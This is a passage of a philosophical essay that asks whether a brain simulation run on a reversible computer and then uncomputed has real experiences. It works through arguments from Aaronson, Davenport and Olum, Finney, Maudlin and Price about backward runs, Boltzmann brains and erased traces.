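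That would support Aaronson's conclusion, but not through the argument from memory, because the simulated person would remember everything she needed to and would lack only the chemistry. A defender of this position would then have to explain why the chemistry matters, as would a defender of Seth's view.

### Recordings of brains, awake and unconscious

Neuroscientists have looked for a link between consciousness and the direction of time in brain activity. *Nonequilibrium brain dynamics as a signature of consciousness* (Sanz Perl et al., 2021) compares waking with sleep and anaesthesia, using electrical recordings from monkeys and brain scans from people. Activity in the unconscious states was closer to equilibrium, where a process looks the same forward and backward. *Temporal irreversibility of neural dynamics as a signature of consciousness* (de la Fuente et al., 2023) describes neural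 networks trained to tell monkeys' brain recordings from the same recordings played backward. The networks did this well for waking monkeys and less well for monkeys in deep sleep or under ketamine.

These results fit the idea that consciousness has an arrow of time, but they don't support the decoherence condition. An anaesthetised brain is still warm and wet. It decoheres constantly and gives off heat, so it meets the requirement for irreversible decoherence about as well as a waking brain does. Whatever disappears under anaesthesia must therefore be something other than irreversible decoherence.

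These studies measure asymmetry in the order of large-scale signals, which a reversible machine can also produce. A counter that runs 1, 2, 3, 4 looks different when played backward, although adding 1 is a logically reversible step. If a program reproduces a waking brain's activity closely enough, simulated electrodes inside it will give recordings as asymmetric in time as real ones. By this measure, the forward run would look like a waking brain, even on a machine that gave off no heat.

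The correlation may also have an ordinary explanation. A waking brain takes in more of its surroundings and responds to them in longer chains of cause and effect, which might make its activity look more directed. The simulated person has such chains too. To test whether irreversibility itself matters, researchers would need two systems with the same activity, only one of which was physically irreversible, and a way to tell which was conscious. Brains can't provide such a pair, because every living brain is physically irreversible.

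### A thinker in a sealed box

Davenport and Olum came to the question through Boltzmann brains that arise as brief fluctuations of empty space. Such a brain can't send out any lasting signal, so its thoughts could never affect anything else. Nobody could converse with it, so it could never pass Turing's test for intelligence. They credit William James with the remark that a difference which makes no difference is no difference, and by that standard the brain's thoughts might as well not exist.

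The same would be true of an ordinary person in a box sealed so perfectly that not even gravitational waves escape. Davenport and Olum find it very strange to say that she would stop counting as an observer when someone closed the lid, especially if she didn't know about it. She could still think "I think, therefore I am," and anyone who denied that she was an observer would have to say that Descartes' argument fails when she makes it.

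One reply is that the person in the box still produces decoherence locally, because her warm body keeps shedding heat into the surrounding air. So she would be conscious under Somers' version of the condition, and only versions that require the traces to escape permanently would exclude her. For an isolated quantum computer, a defender of the condition can reply that Descartes' argument works only for someone who is really thinking. A machine that goes through the steps corresponding to "I think" may not be thinking anything.

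The second reply is right that the operator can't prove the simulated person is conscious by pointing out that the program contains the right sentence. But the reply is awkward for the person who gives it, because he became sure of his own consciousness without checking where his photons were going. If the condition is true, a simulated philosopher could reason in exactly the same way and be wrong, so "I am conscious" becomes a hypothesis about the speaker's surroundings. Most people are much more certain of their own consciousness than of any such hypothesis.

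### Thoughts that become real later

Davenport and Olum's next objection is about timing. Suppose someone brings a measuring device to a region of empty space and finds a Boltzmann brain there. If the device supplies enough energy, the brain decoheres and continues to exist. But the brain could have had many thoughts before anyone measured it. If only decohered thoughts are real, those thoughts became real after the brain had finished having them.

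The electron experiment can be adapted to include a simulated person whose ten minutes run only if the electron takes the upper slit. If an experimenter opens the box just as the computer reaches Sn, half the time he finds that her ten minutes have run, and half the time that they never started. When he finds a completed run, its traces spread into the room and he can no longer restore the interference. If experience needs an irreversible record, her pain in minute three would be real because he opened the box in minute ten.

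Davenport and Olum mention a possible reply from quantum mechanics. Physicists accept that an electron may have no definite spin in a given direction until someone measures it, so perhaps it is no more problematic for the reality of a thought to depend on a later event. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because nobody supposes that the electron has a point of view on its spin. If the simulated person is conscious in minute three, her pain is already a fact for her then, and nothing the experimenter does later can determine whether it occurred.

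Aaronson can avoid the problem by saying that the mere possibility of reversing her shows that she wasn't conscious. But this has the odd consequence that if the experimenter opens the box and moves her into a body like ours, she might become conscious at that moment, with a vivid memory of ten minutes of pain that nobody had felt.

Wolfgang's randomly positioned mirror, which may or may not return escaped photons to the machine, could lengthen the delay further. Aaronson denied that the computer would be conscious in either case and compared the mirror to copying. He said that copying a program doesn't make the original unconscious, but the fact that somebody *could* copy it is a clue that it was never conscious.

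If a later event settled whether the person had been in pain, the delay could be arbitrarily long. With the mirror a light-year away, the photons would take a year to reach it, and until then there would be no fact about whether she had been in pain. Aaronson's answer removes the delay, but it makes her pain depend on the available equipment rather than on what happens in the machine.

### How much has to escape

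Wolfgang had begun with a simpler worry, that the escape of one photon might make a large quantum computer conscious. Aaronson replied that one photon carries away too little information to matter. This avoids the absurd result but doesn't settle how much information has to escape for the computer to be conscious. The loss of interference can't settle it either, because a single photon that reveals whether the computer ran destroys the interference bands, even if it carries no information about what the person was thinking.

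Another commenter, Daniel Freeman, preferred to treat Aaronson's idea as a matter of degree. He imagined a machine called the F-Wave III that simulates two copies of him having a conversation in a well-insulated box. He couldn't see how the conversation would feel any different to a copy than to him. He then connected the simulation to the outside world in steps, first through a detector whose random clicks make a tiny measurement on a carbon atom in a simulated eyeball, then through a button that warms the simulated room by ten degrees, and finally through a monitor and microphone. Each connection ties the copies more closely to the arrow of time outside. Aaronson called this "a very fair reaction".

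If the amount of pain depends on how much information escapes, one photon would make almost no difference, which avoids the single-photon problem. But an engineer could then make a simulated person's pain worse by letting the computer's insulation deteriorate, while error correction kept every step of the program the same. The person's screams and memories would not change, so it is hard to see what "worse" would mean to her.

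The scale would make more sense as a measure of how confident outsiders should be that she is conscious, because people who can talk to her through a microphone have more evidence than people who can't. But how much evidence they have doesn't determine whether she is in pain.

### Someone who gives the same reasons

A commenter who signed as N put the objection about reports most directly. If someone simulated a person with a keen interest in consciousness, the simulation would claim to be conscious and could describe its experiences. If the simulation isn't conscious, its reasons for claiming to be have nothing to do with consciousness. But the original person makes the same claims for the same internal reasons, so her reasons would seem to be unconnected to her consciousness too.

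Aaronson answered by comparing the simulation to a chatbot. A programmer can easily make a chatbot as simple as ELIZA, an early program that mimicked conversation, claim to be conscious. Nobody takes the claim seriously, because anyone can expose the program by asking whether Mount Everest is bigger than a shoebox, or by asking the same question three times. A full simulation of a brain would pass any such test, but Aaronson says that someone with access to its code could still expose it by running a second copy with the same inputs and random numbers and getting exactly the same answers.

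The comparison shows that claiming to be conscious isn't enough. N could accept this, since N's objection concerns the reasons behind the claim. A stored phrase explains a chatbot's claim to be in pain, while the explanation of a woman's claim includes an injury, her attention to it, her memory of the last few seconds and her wish for it to stop. The simulated person has a counterpart to each of these, and each counterpart helps to produce the next. Running a second copy of the simulated person would show that her answers are predictable. To conclude that she isn't conscious, Aaronson also has to assume that a conscious being can't be this predictable, which the functionalist denies.

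Mitchell Porter, another commenter, gave a better reply. He imagined simulating how a building would burn and then using smoke machines to produce the same column of smoke. The fire brigade would come, but their coming wouldn't show that smoke from a real fire has nothing to do with burning. In the same way, consciousness could cause people's reports about it even if something else causes the same reports in a simulation.

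Porter is right that the same effect can have different causes, but the simulation copies the steps that lead up to the report, while a smoke machine copies only the smoke. If consciousness affects the brain through something the simulation leaves out, the brain's next step should at some point depend on that missing thing. It could be the microscopic fluctuations that Aaronson thinks may prevent a brain from having a clean digital abstraction layer. If neuroscientists found that people's reports of pain depended on such fluctuations in a way no program could reproduce, N's objection would fail, because an exact simulation would be impossible. Nobody has shown this, and the ten-minute example assumes that the simulation matches the brain step by step.

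### One of 1,010 computers

Physicists can usually dismiss the question of whether the computer behind the slit really ran, but Davenport and Olum argue that someone who might be inside such a computer cannot. They imagine 1,000 boxes, each containing the electron experiment with a reversible computer that simulates a human brain, and 10 ordinary computers that simulate human thought and never reverse it. During the night, someone copies a sleeping woman's brain state into all 1,010 machines and destroys her body. She wakes up knowing all this, but not which machine she is in.

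To work out the odds, she has to decide which machines contain someone in her position. Cosmologists call the set of observers among whom a person should consider herself typical her reference class. Since her situation would feel the same in every machine, the answer depends only on which runs count:

| Which runs in the 1,000 boxes count | Number that count | Odds of being in a box rather than an ordinary computer |
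|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1,000 | 100 to 1 |
| Each counts as half a run, because the electron takes both paths | 500 | 50 to 1 |
| Only runs that someone stops at the halfway point and opens, say 200 | 200 | 20 to 1 |
| None | 0 | Zero |

The odds in the first row would double if "unthinking" her thoughts during the backward run counted as a second experience.

These odds affect what she should expect to feel, though not what she could win outside the simulation, because anything she wins in a reversed machine disappears when the machine uncomputes it. Suppose that the 1,000 reversed simulations lead to ten minutes of severe pain and the 10 ordinary ones lead to a pleasant morning. She has about a 99% chance of being in pain soon if every reversed run counts, and nothing to fear if none does. When she wakes, it would be odd to tell her not to worry because the machine will later run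 backward.

The third row raises the problem of timing again. The experimenter may not yet have decided how many boxes to open when she works out the odds. She could average over his possible decisions, as people do with any unknown future event. But his decision would, strangely, also determine whether anyone in those boxes had been working out the odds.

Davenport and Olum find neither choice entirely satisfactory. Excluding the reversed runs means denying that a brain which thinks "I think, therefore I am" exists in the relevant sense, and who counts may not be settled until much later. Including them seems to mean including Boltzmann brains that arise as fluctuations in empty space, since those can't leave a trace either. They put the probability of such a fluctuation at roughly exp(−10⁵⁰) for a one-kilogram brain that lasts a tenth of a second. In an endless universe, even that is enough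 for these brains to outnumber ordinary people.

But someone can accept that the reversed computers have experiences without accepting that Boltzmann brains do. Boddy, Carroll and Pollack doubted that anything happens in empty space because its state as a whole doesn't change, and the brain appears only when one considers a small region by itself. A running reversible computer does change. It passes through S1, S2 and the rest in order, and an experimenter who opened it partway through could find the person in the middle of a thought.

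## Whether the backward run is experienced

A reversible computer returns to S0 by passing through all the states of the forward run in reverse order. Even if the forward run was painful, it remains an open question whether the simulated person experiences the backward run and, if so, what it is like.

### Running backward and running out of order

A simulated woman reaches for a hot pan (state A), touches it (B), feels the burn (C), wishes the pain would stop (D) and thinks back over what happened (E). The forward run starts at A and computes each later state from the one before it. The backward run starts at E and computes D from E, C from D, B from C and A from B.

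The backward run is different from computing ordinary stretches of her life out of order, though the two are easy to confuse. When Corbin claimed that a machine would be just as conscious running backward, *Re: Reversible Computation and Experience* (Fehlinger, 2001) compared the idea to a scene in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. In the scene, a simulated man called Paul counts aloud while a computer works through ten seconds of his life in reverse order. It computes his final brain state first, including memories of seconds it has yet to compute.

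Corbin answered that Egan's computer never really runs backward, because each piece is an ordinary forward computation, from D to E, then from C to D, and so on. He also thought Egan had been vague about how the computer reaches the late states. Some equations can be solved directly for a later time, but in anything as complex as a person's life, a computer needs each state to calculate the ones after it. An engineer could obtain D by running the person from A to E and saving every state, but by then the person would already have lived through them all in the usual order.

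Someone who thinks it makes no difference when each piece runs can accept that Paul has experiences without accepting that the backward run produces any, because no piece runs forward there.

### Five answers

Corbin himself answered that she has the same experience again. He reasoned that the backward run is exactly what would happen if the arrow of time were reversed, and that there is no standpoint from which anyone could claim that time runs one way at one moment and the other way at another.

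Another answer is that she has the experience in reverse order, with the pain first and the pan afterwards. But to feel in state D that she had just come from E, she would need to retain something of E. State D contains a memory of C and nothing of E, whichever way the machine is running. At D it therefore seems to her that the burn came before the wish for relief, and only someone watching the machine would see the order reversed.

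Davenport and Olum say that if the first half of the computation counts as an observer, one could count the "unthinking" half as a time-reversed observer who is mistaken about the direction of time. Suppose the machine is retracing the third minute of a ten-minute run. The simulated woman would believe that the operator pressed the button three minutes ago, when it was really seventeen. Davenport and Olum conclude that a Boltzmann brain in empty space would have a 50% chance of making this mistake, because the state of empty space is the same in both directions of time. The woman who wakes up in one of 1,010 computers would have nearly the same chance if both halves count, because 1,000 of the 2,010 runs she could be in go backward.

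Corbin rejected the idea that the backward run turns her pain into something good that cancels the original pain, saying that un-experiencing something fun would not be "un-fun". One could also hold that she feels nothing during the backward run, because the machine is no longer carrying out the process that makes up a mind.

In his reply to Corbin's argument, the programmer Hal Finney (2001) suspected that the question had no answer and said that people should "un-ask" it. He asked what it would feel like to have memories erased rather than stored, and pointed out that nobody could find out by asking. If the operator questions the person after the machine has undone a step, she answers exactly as if the step had never happened. Stopping the machine at D on its way back doesn't help, because it has to run forward again for her to speak. She will then describe the pan and the burn, because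 D contains those memories.

Finney is right about the evidence, but it doesn't follow that there is no fact about whether the backward run is experienced. The simulated woman's reports can't confirm that she felt pain in the forward run either. If the operator had loaded D into a new machine that had never run A, B or C, she would have described the burn just as vividly. Anyone who concludes from Finney's argument that the backward pain is indeterminate should conclude the same about the forward pain.

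Finney also suggested, more modestly, that it doesn't always make sense to ask where and when consciousness occurs. He wrote that anyone has evidence only that the computation existed and was completed. On this view, there could be a fact that she suffered but no fact about whether she suffered during the forward run, the backward run or both. This is easier to accept than a pain that neither exists nor fails to exist, but it leaves open whether the backward run adds anything.

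### States, causes and the inverse program

If her experience depends only on which states occur, the backward run counts as much as the forward run. By the same principle, she would also have the experience if an engineer saved states A to E during one run and later loaded them into memory one after another. None of the loaded states would influence the next, and few people would accept that she experiences anything in this case.

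The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed a stricter test for whether a physical system carries out a computation. With enough ingenuity, someone could match the successive states of even a rock with those of a program, so Chalmers also requires that the parts of the system correspond to the parts of the program's state and that the right causal links hold between them. Whenever the system is in the state that corresponds to D, it must go on to the one that corresponds to E, and a different state would have led to a different next state.

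By this test, the returning machine carries out the inverse program rather than the person's, because it goes from D to C. Chalmers also holds that two systems with the same detailed causal organisation have the same experiences, but this principle doesn't establish whether the backward run is conscious, because the two runs are organised differently. A functionalist who follows him therefore loses the main reason for thinking that the backward run is conscious, but has no proof that it isn't.

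The controlled-NOT gate that stores her memory of the burn shows the difference. On the forward run, if an experimenter changes the burn bit from 1 to 0 just before the gate copies it, the memory register stays at 0 and she remembers no burn, so her memory depends on the burn. On the backward run, the register already holds 1, and she has already passed through every thought that relied on it. If the experimenter changes the burn bit to 0 before the gate runs in reverse, the gate fails to clear the register, and she arrives at A with a memory of a burn that hasn't happened. But nothing he does to the burn then can affect her memory of it in E.

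The same problem arises for pain as for memory if a state counts as pain because of its causes and effects. In the forward run, an injury leads to pain, which leads to a wish for the pain to stop. The backward run reverses this order, so the wish leads to the pain and the pain leads to the injury. Functionalists usually assign pain the role of being caused by damage and causing a desire for relief, and no state in the backward run has that role.

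The backward run is also much more fragile than the forward one. Finney (2005), in *RE: The Time Deniers*, pointed out that a computer can run a quite sloppy snapshot of a brain forward and still produce normal thoughts, whereas a final snapshot must be exact in every detail to run backward properly. Similarly, many different motions will scramble an egg, but only a precise set will unscramble it. As with the particles in Mlodinow and Brun's vessel, a small change at E can lead back to a past in which nothing makes sense. Corbin allowed that functionalists might require a mind to be able to cope with many possible inputs, and the backward run seems to lack this ability.

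Corbin's side can reply that causes have no direction in fundamental physics. Finney thought causality, like time, is "in the eye of the beholder". In a gas at equilibrium, if particle A hits B and B then hits C, one can describe the collisions equally well in the opposite order. The correspondent he was answering pictured causal structure as a web of events whose links have no direction. The forward and backward runs have the same web, so both could produce experience, while the film of saved states would lack such links and produce no experience.

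| Process | Do all her states occur? | Does each state depend on its neighbour? | Do her earlier states produce her later ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward run | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Forward pieces in shuffled order | Yes | Yes, within each piece | Yes, within each piece |
| Backward run | Yes | Yes | No |
| Saved states loaded like film frames | Yes | No | No |

Treating the links as undirected is a better defence of Corbin than saying that only the states matter. But causes can have a direction even if the basic laws don't. In *Two Accounts of Laws and Time*, the philosopher Barry Loewer traces the direction of causation to what people can control, which he explains by the growth of entropy. An operator who changes a bit at D during the return changes C, B and A but not E. By that standard, causes in the returning machine run from E to A, against the order of her life.

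In *Boltzmann Brains, consciousness and the arrow of time*, Finney (2008) considered a case in which causes seem to be missing altogether. The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann had suggested that a gas left alone for long enough will occasionally become ordered by chance and then decay again. If the fluctuation is big enough to contain people, those who exist while order is increasing walk and talk backward. They remember things that are still to come and forget them once they have happened. A nerve cell fires as though its neighbour were about to fire, and the neighbour then does so by chance.

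Finney leaned towards thinking these people are conscious. He argued that it would be remarkable if consciousness depended on which phase was running when the laws of physics don't distinguish the two. He accepted the surprising consequence that causality can't play a significant role in consciousness. Stathis Papaioannou, who replied to him, doubted that an event lacks a cause just because it happens by luck. He asked whether it would be an event without a cause if all the air in a room moved to one side because its molecules happened to be travelling that way. Günther Greindl said he had once held that consciousness depends directly on material states, so that the forward and backward versions would be the same from the inside. He had since given up this view, partly because it left "a quite strange tangle of states".

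The gates take the machine from E to D every time, so the simulated person's return doesn't depend on luck. That makes it a better candidate for experience than Finney's backward people, but a weaker one than the forward run, in which the causes also occur in the order her memories and desires require.

### Maudlin on time-reversed people

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, has argued that a time-reversed person may have no mental life. He was answering people who deny that time passes and who expect that a person whose physical processes all ran in reverse would notice no difference. Maudlin replied that nobody has a reason to believe this. In an ordinary brain, a nerve cell releases molecules that spread out to the next cell. In the reversed brain, scattered molecules would converge on the first cell and enter it. If mental life depends on physical processes, one can't assume that such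 different processes would produce the same experiences, or any.

Maudlin's argument belongs to a larger view, described by Loewer, that time has a built-in direction and the laws of nature produce later states from earlier ones. Prosser (2007), in *Could We Experience the Passage of Time?*, reports a similar reply from Maudlin about a world without the passage of time. Maudlin says such a world would have an extra dimension of space instead of time, so we can't assume that anyone in it would have experiences like ours.

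Prosser holds that experience depends on the physical state of the world and that the passage of time has no influence on physical events. When a woman says that time seems to be passing, earlier physical events fully explain her words without the passage of time, apart perhaps from some randomness. If he is right, the passage of time can't determine whether a person has a mental life. But this doesn't refute Maudlin's point about the molecules, because the order in which they move is a physical fact.

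*The Flow of Time*, by Price, presents the dispute over "backward brains" as one between Maudlin and Boltzmann. Boltzmann thought that the universe as a whole has no preferred direction of time, just as space has no up or down. Price takes Boltzmann's side in *Time's Arrow and Eddington's Challenge* (2010). He compares time to a long room in which all the chairs face the same end. The arrangement of the chairs needs explaining, but it doesn't give the room a direction. Likewise, entropy might grow in one direction of time here and in the opposite direction in some remote region. We and the people there would each describe the other as living backward. It would be arbitrary to deny that they have minds on the basis of the direction in which they live.

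Loewer raises the related objection that even if time had Maudlin's built-in direction, entropy could grow the other way, and people's knowledge and influence would follow the direction of entropy growth. Maudlin's direction would therefore not explain why people remember the past and act on the future. Claudio Mazzola finds shortcomings in Maudlin's reply to Price on a related point, the direction in which time is supposed to flow, but believes there is a more effective objection to Price.

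Neither side's argument fits the ten-minute case exactly, because the returning machine isn't a time-reversed object. On Maudlin's view, both halves of its run go forward in time, and the laws produce each state from the one before. The direction he thinks is built into time therefore gives no reason to discount the return. The only part of his argument that still applies is the claim that a different process might not produce the same mind, and a functionalist who cares about causes can accept that without believing that time passes.

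Price's defence of backward people, however, concerns regions in which *everything* runs backward. A desktop computer gives off heat during both the forward and the backward run, whereas a true reversal would draw the heat back in from the room. Corbin's claim that the backward run is exactly what a reversed arrow of time would produce is therefore true of the program's states but not of the machine, though it could be true of an ideal machine that gives off no heat. Anyone who agrees with Price about time and accepts that the ideal machine's forward run is painful can distinguish the backward run only by its connection to the outside world, such as the operator's ability to intervene.

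The astronomer Arthur Eddington, whom Price discusses, suggested that people's sense of time might come from "entropy-clocks" somewhere in the brain. If the simulated brain has such a clock, it reads the same at D on both runs. This supports Davenport and Olum's description of the return. If she feels anything during it, she feels time going from A to E.

### Whether reversal could turn pain into pleasure

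An inverse step removes the effect of an earlier step on the machine's memory, but it does not replace the state in the middle with an opposite one. If the memory held a 7 at some point in the forward run, it holds a 7, not −7, at the same point in the backward run. The idea that the backward run turns pain into relief is probably appealing because of an analogy with arithmetic. Subtracting 3 cancels adding 3, so one might expect the backward run to cancel the pain with an equal amount of pleasure.

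Running the simulation backward could turn pain into pleasure only if valence, the felt goodness or badness of a state, depends on the direction in which the state is changing. Valence would then behave like velocity. If a ball rolls along a table and then retraces its path, it passes through the same positions with its velocity reversed. If valence instead belongs to each state, as position does, then C is exactly as bad on the way back.

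Someone could reasonably hold that feeling good consists in things getting better and feeling bad in things getting worse. But an improvement feels like one only if something in the person compares the present with the moment before. Suppose her comfort falls from 9 in state A to 7, 5, 3 and finally 1 in state E, then rises by 2 at each step of the backward run. In state D, her comfort is 3 and she remembers that it was 5, so she registers a loss of 2. That comparison is part of state D, so the machine reproduces it unchanged on the way back.

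A defender of the idea could say that valence depends on the run's actual direction, even if nothing in her registers it. She would then be enjoying herself at D while thinking that it hurts and wishing it would stop. But if someone can be that wrong about whether she is in agony, her thoughts during the forward run aren't good evidence of pain either, and we lose the original reason for worrying about her.

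Even this version would not turn pain into pleasure in general. A pain that stays at the same strength for ten minutes would be the same in reverse. So would a pain that fades as gradually as it built up. Only a pain that grows and never eases would become a steady improvement.

Causes and effects do not support the idea that the return is pleasant either. Pleasure usually makes people try to prolong what they are doing. On the return, the state that was pain leads to her touching the pan, but not because she wants more of anything, so it may have lost the causal role of pain without gaining that of pleasure. If the causal objection succeeds, the return contains no feeling.

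### A computer driven by heat

Finney raised a harder case for Corbin, in which the machine constantly changes direction. The random motion of molecules pushes what Charles Bennett calls a Brownian computer from state to state. It might go from A to B to C, back to B, on to C and D, then back again. If each step produces a little experience, Finney wrote, the person thinks thought 1, then thought 2, then thought 2 backward, then forward again. When the machine finally reaches E, she has no memory of the reversals and remembers one smooth run.

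Finney at first described the two directions as equally likely. Hanson (2001), replying in the same thread, corrected this to *nearly* equally likely, because a machine needs a small bias to do anything predictable. Finney agreed but added that the bias can be as small as one likes if one is willing to wait. With no bias, the machine typically gets only about √t states from its start in t steps, or about a million states in a trillion steps.

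If the chance of a forward step is p, the machine advances by 2p − 1 states per step on average. Away from the ends of the run, the average number of visits to each state is therefore

visits = 1/(2p − 1)

Multiplying this by p gives the number of times the machine takes each step forward, and multiplying by 1 − p gives the number of times it takes the step backward.

| Chance of a forward step | Visits to each state | Times it takes each step forward | Times it takes each step backward |
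|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.51 | 50 | 25.5 | 24.5 |
| 0.501 | 500 | 250.5 | 249.5 |

With p = 0.51, advancing a simulated life by ten minutes takes 255 minutes' worth of forward steps and 245 minutes' worth of backward steps. The advantage is low energy use, since these odds require a driving energy of only about 0.04 kT per step, roughly a seventeenth of Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit.

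Corbin was willing to count all the repeats. He held that a repeated experience matters as much as the original, even if nobody remembers the repetition. If he and Finney went to the same party and only he ran on a machine that kept backtracking, he might be able to prove that the party had "lasted longer" for him. He might prefer this machine to one that went straight through but used twice the entropy, unless the experience was bad.

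Several people objected that Finney had picked an unusual machine. Leitl (2001) called Finney's definition of reversibility strange, since the term in its usual sense implies nothing about the odds of stepping back. Hanson agreed. Corbin later accepted the Brownian computer as a perfectly good design but said that most people have in mind something like the billiard-ball model, in which idealised balls bounce along a fixed path and never turn back by themselves. Bradbury (2001) also preferred the billiard-ball model, and thought the important question was whether a computer erases bits, not what drives it.

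These objections show that reversible computers don't have to wander back and forth, but they leave open what happens to a person simulated on one that does. Finney replied that his machine works in principle and that some of the processing of DNA in living cells resembles it. He added that, for all anyone knows, our universe is running on such a computer and his readers had un-read and re-read his message half a dozen times. Bennett (1982) called designs like the billiard-ball model unrealistic outside quantum physics because they need perfectly precise parts and complete protection from thermal noise.

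Finney also mentioned a proposal from another mailing list that people should expect to find themselves in the moments of experience that occur most often. Since a Brownian computer repeats every moment many times, this might make it more likely than not that we are running on one. This follows only if each repeat counts as a separate experience, which is the question the case was meant to test.

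The case is a weaker test of this than it appears from the figures, because most of the backtracking covers very short distances. With p = 0.51, the chance that the machine will ever fall back k states from its current one is (0.49/0.51)ᵏ, which is about 2% for 100 states and about 4 in 10¹⁸ for 1,000. A program that works through a brain neuron by neuron needs many millions of steps for a tenth of a second of thought. Corbin himself remarked that "the feel" of something is a rather long computational process. If so, no feeling on this machine ever runs backward from end to end. Small parts of the computation go back and forth while the whole moves slowly forward, and calling this one slow experience is at least as natural as calling it 50 quick ones.

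The person would relive whole seconds in reverse only if the bias were far smaller. If a second of her life takes a billion steps, the chance of a forward step could exceed the chance of a backward step by only about one in two billion. The machine would then visit each state about two billion times, and it would matter a great deal whether the backward passes hurt.

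## Whether erasing every trace changes what happened

Whatever the simulated person feels on the way back, the machine ends at S0 with nothing in its memory to show that it ever left. It is tempting to conclude that her pain is cancelled, but that conclusion runs together three different claims:

- Nobody can find out whether she was in pain.
- She was in pain, and no trace of it remains.
- She was not in pain.

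An event can leave traces that people and their instruments will never detect. If a dinosaur broke a toe seventy million years ago and no fossil of the foot survives, nobody will ever learn of it, but the animal's cry moved the air and its body gave off heat, some of which left the Earth as radiation. For no trace to remain, the process has to be so well isolated that interference returns at full strength, as in Davenport and Olum's electron experiment. Even then, concluding that she was not in pain requires a philosophical principle, for instance that an event is real only while the world is still different because of it.

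Someone can also know about an event that left no trace. Suppose an operator sets a timer so that an isolated quantum computer runs the simulation at noon and has uncomputed it by 12:20. Nothing inside the machine is different afterwards, but she knows the simulation ran, much as an astronomer can calculate that there was an eclipse nobody reported. If the laws of physics are one-to-one, there is always some basis for such an inference, because a world in which she set the timer can never become exactly like one in which she didn't, even if the only difference left is a trace of her decision and not of the pain.

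Davenport and Olum's electron removes that difference too, but only by putting the computer in a superposition of running and not running. Followers of Everett would say the run happened in one of the two alternatives, while others would say there is no fact about whether it happened. On either view, this is not a case where a definite run happened and every trace of it was then erased.

### Destroying every record of an atrocity

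Aaronson acknowledged in his talk that his proposal might sound immoral, since it would allow someone to torture a program that begged for its life. He answered that someone could then rewind the program, which would erase its memories of the torture and also "uncompute" the torture itself, or perhaps "untorture" the program. Members of his audience then turned to real victims and discussed whether an atrocity such as the Holocaust would never have happened if someone destroyed every record of it in the physical world. Many of them were surprised that Aaronson was willing to accept that conclusion.

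He tried to explain that erasing "all records" would mean reversing the entire physical history of the Earth and its neighbourhood. Burning the books, destroying museum collections and silencing the witnesses would fall far short, because the air, the soil and the light already on its way from the Earth would still be different. People have no experience of anything like this outside certain quantum interference experiments.

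The commenter Resuna called it cowardly to argue that torture is real only if there is evidence of it. Aaronson thought this objection might rest on a misunderstanding. He imagined a supernova that destroys the Earth and leaves only debris and some light, too faint for any alien to detect. The aliens would never know whether anyone had lived there, but he wrote that they should still conclude that if people had, their joys and sufferings were real, because in some sense "the universe knows".

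He makes an exception only where any evidence of the suffering would violate physical law, for example where the suffering occurs in one branch of a double-slit experiment that then recombines with the other. Even then, he says that we have no reason to think there was suffering, as opposed to a simulation of suffering on a quantum computer. He does not say that people suffered and that we may ignore it.

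On Aaronson's view, nothing about the person's pain changes in minute twenty. In minute three she is already part of a machine that someone could reverse, and he takes this as a sign that she already feels nothing. This differs from retroactive cancellation, which would require her pain to be a fact in minute three but no longer a fact in minute twenty. Words such as "untorture" suggest that there was a torture to remove, which he denies.

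He is also willing to apply the idea to the Holocaust, which fits badly with his answer to wolfgang. There, he would rather give up the proposal than conclude that humans whose traces someone could reverse had never been conscious. The same should hold for an atrocity. If nobody can reverse it, it happened and the victims suffered, and if somebody can, his proposal is wrong and gives no reason to doubt their suffering.

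The condition could instead depend only on the actual future, so that the operator's later decision to reverse the machine settles whether the person was ever in pain. That would be strange, but it would not be cancellation either. In *Bringing About the Past* (1964), the philosopher Michael Dummett described a chief who dances so that the young men of his tribe will be brave on a lion hunt, and who keeps dancing after the hunt is over, while they are still on their way home. The chief wants them to have been brave all along, not to turn cowardice into bravery. Dummett argued that this is harder to dismiss as absurd than it seems, provided the chief does not yet know how they behaved. An operator with the same sort of influence would make it the case that there had never been any pain, so she would have none to remove.

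Aaronson added that if there was suffering after all, whoever set up the experiment could make it up to the victims by simulating them again in indescribable joy. Such compensation makes sense only if the suffering happened.

### What the starting state still determines

Uncomputing also leaves the content of the ten minutes recoverable. S0 and the program together determine every state up to Sn, so anyone who has both can work out exactly what the person would go through in minute three. But no one can tell from S0 whether anyone lived through those minutes. After a fire in a court archive, by contrast, historians may be certain that a trial took place but unable to recover what the witnesses said.

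Recovering the erased content may itself cause harm. Unless there is a shortcut to the later states, an investigator who wants to know how bad the third minute was has to run the simulation again, and if the first run was painful, the second is too.

The simulation's content could also be derived from its initial conditions before the machine ever ran. Daniel Freeman, who imagined the F-Wave III, reasoned from reversibility that he could not see how running a reversible torture simulation would be any more despicable than writing down its initial conditions. But he also thought that a conversation inside such a machine would feel the same to his copy as to him. A sheet of paper with S0 written on it doesn't feel anything, but if a conversation would feel the same to the copy, torture should too.

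Aaronson warned that someone who accepts that a simulation can be conscious may come to wonder, as the physicist Max Tegmark does, why it has to run on anything physical. The decimal digits of π presumably encode a description of everyone's life, yet nobody worries about the people described there. Most people who think simulations can suffer insist that the program has to run somewhere. They therefore think that running a program adds something to its description, so they can't infer that nothing was lost from the fact that the description survives, or that nothing happened from the fact that the machine returns to S0.

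### Philosophers on a past without traces

The question of whether an event stops being part of history once its effects are gone is older than these machines. Eternalists hold that past, present and future events are equally real. Hilary Putnam defended this view in *Time and Physical Geometry* (1967) by appealing to special relativity, in which observers moving relative to each other disagree about which distant events are happening now. If eternalists are right and the simulated person is in pain at 12:03, her pain is a permanent part of the world's history. What the machine does at 12:20 is a later part of that history and doesn't remove her pain from it.

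The philosopher Arthur Prior objected to eternalism with an example about pain. In *Thank Goodness That's Over* (1959), he observed that someone who says these words after an ordeal is glad that it is past, not that it ended on a particular date, which she could have known all along. If her pain is as real as it ever was and merely has an earlier date, it is not clear what she has to be glad about. An eternalist can answer, and this seems a good answer, that it is reasonable to care more about future pains without believing that past ones are unreal. A more serious limitation here is that eternalism is a view about how real past events are, not about which events took place, so it can't settle whether the run is part of history if the electron took neither slit in particular.

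Presentists, including Prior, hold that only present things exist. They usually accept that there are truths about the past, but they must explain what makes those truths true when the events no longer exist. Traces can't make them true, because a scar is only evidence of an injury, and a surgeon could fake one. John Bigelow, in *Presentism and Properties* (1996), proposed that the world now has properties that concern the past, such as having contained a person in pain at 12:03. If the simulation ran, the world has this property even though no instrument could detect it in the machine.

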